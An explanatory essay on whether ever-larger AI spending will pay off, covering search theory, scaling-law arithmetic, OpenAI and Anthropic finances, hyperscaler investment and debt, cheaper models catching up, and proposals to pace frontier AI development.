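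Some prominent researchers accept that much better AI is possible but doubt that the current kind of spending will produce it. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling up language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the age of scaling ended in 2025 and the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". The article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. If Sutskever is right, researchers will still need a lot of computing power, but investors will find it harder to predict what they will get for their money.

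### Deciding on the next step

Whether a company should spend more on AI depends on how much of the remaining upside the additional spending would capture, not just on how large that upside is. Suppose the best possible AI would be worth $10 trillion more than today's. Spending another $100 billion would be a good investment if it closed 2% of that gap, creating $200 billion of value, but a bad one if it closed only 0.5%, creating $50 billion.

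The economist Martin Weitzman worked out a rule for such decisions in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). A searcher faces several projects, each with a known cost and an uncertain reward. The searcher can try them one at a time, stop whenever they like and keep the best result found so far. Weitzman gave each project a threshold z, defined by

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

Here c is the project's cost, X is its uncertain reward and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The threshold is the value a searcher would already need to have for the project to break even. The best strategy is to try the project with the highest threshold first and stop once the best result so far exceeds the threshold of every remaining project.

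| Project | Cost | Possible reward | Chance of success | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 20% | 50 |
| B | 10 | 60 | 80% | 47.5 |
| C | 10 | 400 | 2% | below zero |

Project C has by far the largest upside, but its average reward is only 8, so it is never worth trying. Someone with no result yet should try A before B, although B is much more profitable on average, because B will still be available if A fails. Someone who already has a result worth 55 should stop. Project A has a one-in-five chance of bringing 100, a gain of 45, so trying it is worth 9 on average but costs 10.

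An AI developer's result in hand is what its existing models can earn. Better methods keep making those models cheaper to run, which raises the standard an expensive new attempt has to meet. The rule therefore supports risky research while the alternatives are poor, and supports less of it as they improve.

Weitzman assumed that the projects are independent and that the searcher knows the odds. In AI, nobody knows the odds, and a disappointing training run is evidence about how the next one will do. Successes can also build on one another. Suppose a run costs 100 and earns only 60, but has a one-in-four chance of making possible a second project with a profit of 400. The run loses 40 by itself, but the chance of the second project is worth 100 on average, so the run is worth 60 overall. A developer can reasonably accept losses on this basis, but only if the chance of the second project is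 real and the developer can afford to wait for it.

The rule also depends on being free to stop spending. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary that relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, puts OpenAI's computing bill at about $750 billion through the end of the decade. To the extent that binding contracts cover this spending, OpenAI is no longer free to stop if the next few models disappoint.

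### Altman's claim and the tenfold test

In the February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future. He claimed that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. But he also claimed that the social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows super-exponentially.

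Whether this overcomes diminishing returns depends on one number. Let m be the factor by which value grows when compute rises tenfold. If m is constant, the value V of compute C is

V = V₀ × m^(log₁₀ C) = V₀ × C^(log₁₀ m)

If each tenfold increase in compute, C, multiplies value by m, then value is V₀C^(log₁₀ m), where V₀ is the value at one unit of compute. The value added by one more unit is proportional to C^(log₁₀ m − 1), which falls as C grows when the exponent is negative. At a fixed price for compute, returns to spending therefore diminish exactly when m is less than 10.

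| Compute | Value if m = 5 | Value added per extra unit | Value if m = 20 | Value added per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 10 | 5 | 0.44 | 20 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.22 | 400 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 0.11 | 8,000 | 8.4 |

With an m of 5, value grows exponentially with intelligence, but each extra unit of compute is still worth less than the one before, so exponential growth in value is not enough for Altman's argument. If growth is super-exponential, m keeps rising, and it will eventually pass 10 if it rises without limit. Altman gave no figures showing whether this happens at a scale anyone can afford.

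Spending on more compute can be profitable even when returns are diminishing. If each unit of compute costs $10 billion, the first creates $100 billion of value, and a tenfold increase in compute multiplies total value by 5, then the next nine units cost $90 billion and create $400 billion. Spending can also lose money when returns are increasing. If the first unit creates only $1 billion and a tenfold increase multiplies total value by 20, the next nine units still cost $90 billion but create $19 billion.

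Company revenue allows a crude estimate of m. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025. At that rate, ten times the compute would correspond to about eight times the revenue, slightly below the threshold.

The result is very different for Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times as much as a year earlier, while its revenue rose 14-fold to $16.3 billion. If the same relationship held, a tenfold increase in spending would multiply revenue about 90 times.

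Neither number measures the return to compute alone. Over the same period, methods improved, more businesses learned to use AI, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales. Anthropic had also started from a low base, earning only 50 cents of revenue per dollar of compute in early 2025, compared with $1.82 a year later. These figures contradict the idea that AI spending has generally stopped paying off, but they cannot show how much of the growth would have happened with less compute.

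### Demand, revenue and the size of the bill

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) suggests that customers are not satisfied with existing models and would value further improvement. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests per active business user rose 1.4-fold overall and 3.5-fold for OpenAI's large reasoning models, so those models' share of requests rose about 2.5-fold.

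The study also tested whether use grew most where the models had improved most. It grouped the tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, into 19 departments such as engineering and marketing. Departments with larger gains from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 tended to increase their use of frontier models faster, with a correlation of 0.34. With only 19 departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the link could be due to chance. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that demand is strong. Requests are an imperfect measure of revenue, since an agent may send many requests to complete one task and lower prices encourage use.

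Revenue has been less steady than use. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to the *Journal* report that Freedom Bunker relays. The *Journal*'s sources blamed the cool reception of GPT-6.2. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest pretraining loss of any model OpenAI had released, and it did extremely well on ARC-AGI-3. Two months is a short record, but it shows that models can improve measurably without bringing in more money.

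OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS' *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The *Financial Times* put the loss at $13.5 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). OpenAI's revenue rose by about $3.3 billion from the previous quarter, and its costs rose by about $4.1 billion if the lower loss figure is correct. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, when it forecasts revenue of $105 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

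Most of the investment comes from the companies that build the data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 as a whole. Bank of America expects up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

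If $730 billion of equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10% a year, it has to earn about $190 billion a year after running costs such as electricity and staff. Investment of $1.163 trillion in 2027 would require about another $310 billion a year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined third-quarter revenue comes to $108 billion a year, before any costs.

The comparison is too harsh in some ways. The four companies also rent computing to thousands of other customers and use AI in their own products, some of the investment has nothing to do with AI, and buildings last much longer than five years. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues each grew by nearly half in one quarter. So the investment could pay off, but only if rapid growth continues for some time.

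The builders have less room for delay than they had in 2025. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish news report, finds that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly all of the $498 billion in cash that their operations brought in. A year earlier, they had invested 64% of their operating cash. In the third quarter, Google, Meta and Amazon together invested $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, while Microsoft still had cash left over.

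The Bank of England raised concerns about AI borrowing in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026. It expects hyperscalers, the large data-centre companies, to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) puts the hyperscalers' bonds at about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

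According to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026), the Bank warned that the financing could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. It did not predict that AI would stop improving. The strain could occur while models were still getting better, if the revenue arrived two years later than the debt repayment schedule required.

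### If cheaper models catch up

Even very valuable improvements could be a poor investment if rivals can soon offer them for less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will bring this about. They compare a leading developer, whose budget grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a small one that always spends $1,000 on training a model. Both benefit equally from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year). Their loss follows a version of the Chinchilla law:

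L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is effective compute, which grows 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold a year for the leader. The table shows the results if both start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 operations.

| Year | Leader's budget | Small developer's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
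| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.036 | 0.0018 | 0.03 | 19 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because both developers are approaching the same floor and the leader gets there first. By year 15, the leader is spending 200 million times as much for an advantage of 0.03.

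In this theory, customers who only want to use a model catch up even sooner. The researchers assume that the size of the model a customer can afford at a fixed price per token grows ninefold each year. With compute-optimal training, a model ten times as large takes about 100 times the compute to train, so the quality customers can afford rises quickly until it matches the best model available.

The paper's evidence is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between the best model overall and the best one priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed sharply by 2025, but scores on that exam have to converge as they approach the maximum. When the paper compared models by size instead of price, the gap seemed constant or growing.

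The conclusion also depends on measuring the leader's advantage as a difference. The ratio between the two reducible losses keeps growing, as the last column of the table shows. The ratio matters more than the difference on long tasks where a single mistake ruins the result. If a model's error rate per step follows its reducible loss, the leader could complete tasks 7 times as long as the small developer's in year 10 and 19 times as long in year 15. Cheap models would then catch up on short tasks and fall further behind on long ones. Gundlach and colleagues found a weaker form of this effect. The leader's advantage lasted longer when they counted a task as done only if the model answered several exam questions correctly.

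The researchers acknowledge that their most important assumption is that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what a model learns, and the researchers are unsure whether their result still holds when these are used. In competitive settings, such as trading or cyber defence, a small advantage can also decide who wins.

The gains of 2026 cast doubt on the assumption that everyone shares the same algorithms. Anthropic treats its methods as trade secrets, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to the company's own use of AI, including models nobody else has. Private methods would widen the leader's advantage in the formula, although the two losses would still eventually converge if public methods kept improving. The steep fall in OpenAI's loss shows that the leaders had not yet reached the part of the curve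 where extra effort changes little. This gives them more time to earn back their investment, though it doesn't refute a forecast about the long run.

The cost of running a model that achieves a given score has been falling about 13-fold a year, so a developer has to earn most of the return on a new ability soon after releasing it. Customers also switch easily. Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI's share of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after the release of GPT-6, then fell to the mid-30s within about three months. The current leader can charge for its advantage, as Anthropic's revenue shows, but it may have to keep investing just to retain its customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* adds that five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing a few of them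 would noticeably reduce its revenue.

### Hooker's case against relying on scale

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, makes a different objection in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). She argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, so it is a mistake to assume that the largest training run will produce the best model. Smaller models now often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Scaling laws predict pretraining loss far better than they predict useful abilities. Developers have also found other ways to improve models, such as better data and more computing when the model is used, which need much less training compute.

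One of Hooker's examples is that Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024) outperforms Falcon 180B (2023), which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But Falcon took only about five times as much compute to train, because Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. The example is therefore good evidence that size alone is a poor guide to ability, but weaker evidence that training compute is a poor guide.

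Hooker wrote during the long period when OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed. The loss fell in 2026, which shows that pretraining was not dying, but Anthropic's small training runs support much of the rest of Hooker's argument. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration came from using compute more efficiently rather than using more of it.

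For investors, this weakens the case for ever larger training runs more than the case for buying chips, because developers use most of their chips for other purposes. But good methods are easier to copy than data centres, so if the gains come mainly from ideas, a company that pays for the research may lose its advantage as soon as an employee leaves or a rival works out what it did.

### The same premise as a case for restraint

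The calculation so far includes only what an investor pays and receives. Suppose a new model would earn its developer a profit of 20 but cause expected harm worth 30 to everyone else, for example by making cyberattacks easier. The developer would gain by building it even though the world as a whole would lose. The calculation also leaves out benefits that customers don't pay for, which strengthen the case for spending. If AI is still far from its limit, both the benefits and the harms could be very large, so a strong belief in future progress can be a reason to slow down.

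Two of the people who expect the largest gains take this view. Jakub Pachocki's essay for OpenAI proposes that developers agree not to exceed certain limits, based on perplexity and other measures, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki thinks AI could produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety research would keep up.

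Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that today's models are capable enough to study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The essay proposes external evaluators inside each company, limits agreed among democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

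*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects a full pause but calls for laws that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. One version would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic is delaying its next pretraining run and moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

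Critics doubt that companies with so much to gain will restrain themselves. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market when Amodei called for a slower pace. thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but asks what would make the required risk reports and audits effective, since a company could meet the formal requirements without following their intent.

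The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development and favours slowing it, has assessed OpenAI's idea in detail. Its *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concludes that a limit on perplexity would be good but weaker than other proposals. Companies could get around it, for example with a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Reinforcement learning alone may also be enough to turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers.

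Larsen and colleagues' other main concern is that companies would keep looking for better algorithms while the limit was in force. The unused discoveries would pile up, and if someone stole them or the limit ended, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. They would therefore prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well as training runs.
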